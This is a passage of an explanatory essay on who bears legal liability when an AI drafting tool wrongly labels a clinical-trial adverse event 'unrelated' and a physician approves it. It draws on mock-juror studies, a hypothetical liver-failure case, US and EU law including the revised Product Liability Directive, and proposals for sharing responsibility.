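| No AI involved | 56.3% | Nearly two-thirds |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | Nearly two-thirds |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI also missed it, and only 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |

Mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found much more harshly than one who had worked without AI. When the AI had missed it too, they judged the radiologist about the same as one without AI, unless they also learned the AI's error rate, which made them more lenient. Bernstein's explanation is that people often think AI gets everything right, and are more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it doesn't (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Jurors may also have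 reasoned that if an AI that rarely misses anything missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see.

The same group then tested whether the order of work matters. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, already knowing about the flag, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, 74 of 140 (53%) did, which is close to the result with no AI.

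A sign-off record that locks in Marsh's first judgement before showing the draft would work something like a double read. But it could also prove that Marsh started with the right answer and then abandoned it, which might look worse to a jury than a plain mistake. The experiment did not test that situation.

In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, says radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". Patients then face unnecessary tests and anxiety. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* similarly reports, from an earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults, that doctors who follow an AI's advice on nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many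 believe.

In a safety review, the harsher judgement would presumably fall on a physician who wrongly changed the tool's "related" to "unrelated". That could usefully discourage physicians from hiding real reactions. But Marsh approved a wrong "unrelated", so Marsh is more like the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed. Fear of contradicting a machine gives nobody a reason to question a false "unrelated", the error that endangers other participants.

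These percentages don't apply directly to research. The mock jurors read a short description and answered one question, without hearing expert witnesses or deciding whether the mistake had caused the injury. They judged a doctor treating a patient, not a safety physician reading about a stranger. Inspectors, who know that software makes mistakes, may give less weight to a flag. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, and in much of the EU judges decide civil cases without a jury.

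### One injury and five parties

Suppose the sponsor has hired a contract research organisation to process its safety reports, and this contractor employs Marsh and licenses the drafting tool from an AI vendor. Marsh approves the "unrelated" draft, and nobody warns the other sites. Three weeks later, a woman at a different hospital develops liver failure on the same drug and needs a transplant. Her investigator had noticed slightly raised liver values at her last visit but kept her on the drug, having heard of no liver problems in the trial.

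To win a negligence claim, the woman generally has to show that someone owed her a duty of care, fell short of a reasonable standard, and so caused her injury. The parties may also have duties to regulators and to one another.

| Party | Duty to regulators | What a negligence claim might ask | Contract and insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Protect participants at the site | Would a careful doctor have stopped the drug or repeated the test? | The sponsor may cover claims, but usually not those due to the investigator's own negligence |
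| Hospital | Few duties specific to this decision | Did it give the investigator enough staff and time? | Agreement with the sponsor; its own liability insurance |
| Sponsor | Report suspected reactions and warn investigators | Did it check that reviewers could catch the tool's errors? | Promises in the consent form; trial insurance |
| Contractor | Differs between the US and the EU | Why did Marsh have six minutes for each draft? | May have to reimburse the sponsor; professional liability insurance |
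| AI vendor | Usually none for the reporting decision | Did it know that drafts could omit dates, and did it warn customers? | Licence may limit what it owes the contractor |

Marsh is not in the table because an employer normally pays for an employee's negligence at work. Marsh could still lose a job, a reputation or a medical licence. One person can therefore be blamed even when a company pays, and paying does not oblige the company to change the workload.

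Causation may be the hardest part for the woman to prove. In the United States, a sponsor has up to fifteen days to warn investigators after deciding that an event must be reported. If her liver had failed ten days after the first case instead of three weeks, the sponsor could have argued that a warning sent on time might still have come too late. It could also argue that her investigator would have kept her on the drug even after a warning.

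Contracts between the companies cannot take away her claim, since she did not sign them, but they affect who pays. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians, notes that device manufacturers often disclaim legal exposure that the clinician still carries. A vendor may go further with an indemnification clause, in which the customer promises to cover the vendor's losses. If the contractor had accepted such a clause, the woman could win against the vendor and the contractor could still have to pay. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, targets these clauses in its new liability framework, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

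**In the United States**, the sponsor must report the harm unless it has transferred that duty to the contractor in writing. The FDA could sanction whichever of them held the duty, but that would not pay for a transplant. No general federal rule requires sponsors to compensate injured participants. If a trial involves more than minimal risk, the consent form must explain whether any compensation or treatment is available, and it may not ask participants to give up their right to sue for negligence. If the form promised to cover medical costs, the woman could try to enforce that promise. Otherwise, her claim would depend on state law. Courts have not settled when a sponsor or its contractor owes a duty directly to participants, and they disagree about whether software counts as a product.

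**In the European Union**, the sponsor remains responsible for work it delegates. Ahmad (2026), in *Human in the Loop, Accountable on the Record*, a consultancy's article on trial safety, applies this to AI, stating that legal responsibility for urgent safety reports stays with the sponsor and does not pass to the contractor, the software provider or the model. EU trial law also requires every member state to have a system, such as insurance or a guarantee, for compensating people injured by taking part in a trial. The terms differ by country. In Germany, the trial insurance must pay even if nobody else is liable, so the woman could receive money without proving that Marsh, or anyone else, made a mistake. If she also sued for negligence, national law would apply.

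### The EU's new product liability rules

The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes a claim against the AI vendor more realistic. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage.

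The new directive explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A sponsor that builds its own tool and puts it into service may count as the manufacturer.

Several provisions would help the woman with the transplant:

- If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
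- If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.
- The vendor's liability to her does not shrink because someone else's mistake contributed to the injury.
- The vendor cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to her.

The third provision matters most when a human is in the loop. If the draft was defective and caused the injury, Marsh's approval would not reduce what the vendor owed her. The vendor might argue that there was no defect, since its instructions told customers to have a physician check every draft. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a tool whose vendor discloses that it misses some reactions is not defective just because it misses one. A court would have to decide whether a vendor can reasonably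 expect a physician to notice missing dates. The experiments on omissions would be useful evidence that a vendor cannot reasonably expect this.

The vendor could also argue that the draft was only information. In 2021, the EU Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. That argument looks weaker for software, because the directive explicitly covers it, but no court has yet applied the new rules to a tool like this one.

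A directive takes effect through national law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass theirs. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law to fit it as far as they can. Countries also have some choice about a defence for defects that were undiscoverable given the scientific knowledge of the time. The woman's lawyer would need to check the relevant country's law and when the vendor first released the tool. If it went on sale in 2025, the old rules would probably apply.

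In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue for fault when an AI system was involved. For instance, courts could in some cases have presumed that a company's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Wilson and colleagues report that citizens' groups had already criticised it for protecting commercial secrets and leaving claimants with a heavy burden of proof.

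Wilson and colleagues also point out that the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to describe their systems as having a human in the loop. It was not meant to cover harm from a human decision that merely took an AI's advice into account. Marsh's approval looks like such a decision, so the withdrawal probably makes little difference to the woman's case. Her claims against the sponsor and the contractor would have depended on ordinary national law either way.

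### Who should carry the cost?

Holding the signer responsible gives reviewers a reason to be careful and gives the injured person someone to turn to. Most of the patients interviewed in *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* cared chiefly about who would help them if a prediction was wrong or caused distress. Developers and health professionals mostly thought that no single person could be held responsible.

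The argument that punishment makes reviewers more careful is less convincing. The mock jurors' judgments suggest that reviewers who fear blame would learn to avoid contradicting the AI rather than to check its work. Punishing Marsh would also leave the next physician with three hours to review thirty drafts.

Making organisations pay for harm puts the cost on those who can help prevent it. The contractor can lower the caseload, the sponsor can test its reviewers, and the vendor can fix the tool. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* gives a reason not to hold the doctor solely responsible: a doctor may be unable to inspect the training data, change an update or detect drift in the system's input data. Bettelheim (2026) reported in November that doctors were seeking legal protection, in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*.

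People who approve decisions should not be shielded from all blame. Someone who signs forty assessments without opening them should not be able to blame the vendor. Companies can also treat compensation as a cost of doing business, and they may settle without explaining what happened. The vendor and the contractor each control only part of the problem, so making one pay for everything gives the other less reason to improve.

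Schemes for sharing responsibility make each party responsible for what it controls. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA has an interest in reducing doctors' liability, but its division is similar to the one *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes. Developers would answer for the stated use, limitations and updates, organisations for local testing and monitoring, and clinicians for applying the output to the patient.

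Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, attributes the problem less to missing law than to duties that nobody has clearly assigned or carried out, and proposes assigning them across the whole life of a system. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* would require a document, before deployment, that names who is responsible for building the model, connecting it to other systems, testing it locally, monitoring it, training its users and reviewing incidents, and who has the authority to suspend it. All of these proposals concern clinical care. A sponsor that adopts the idea should also name whoever sets the reviewers' caseload.

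Such a document shows who should have acted, but not how to divide the cost of a liver transplant. Five parties can each argue that another's failure was decisive, and an injured person may run out of money before they finish. The EU directive partly deals with this by allowing a claimant to recover the full amount from any one of several companies liable for the same damage. Insurance that pays without proof of fault is faster, and it suits trials especially well because participants accept risks partly for other people's benefit. The insurer and the companies can then argue about reimbursement without involving the injured person.

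Even if the woman were paid quickly, the sponsor would still owe her an explanation of why nobody warned her investigator. Payment would not settle what should happen to Marsh either. A professional body could fairly ask about the signatures, provided somebody also asks the contractor about the deadline.
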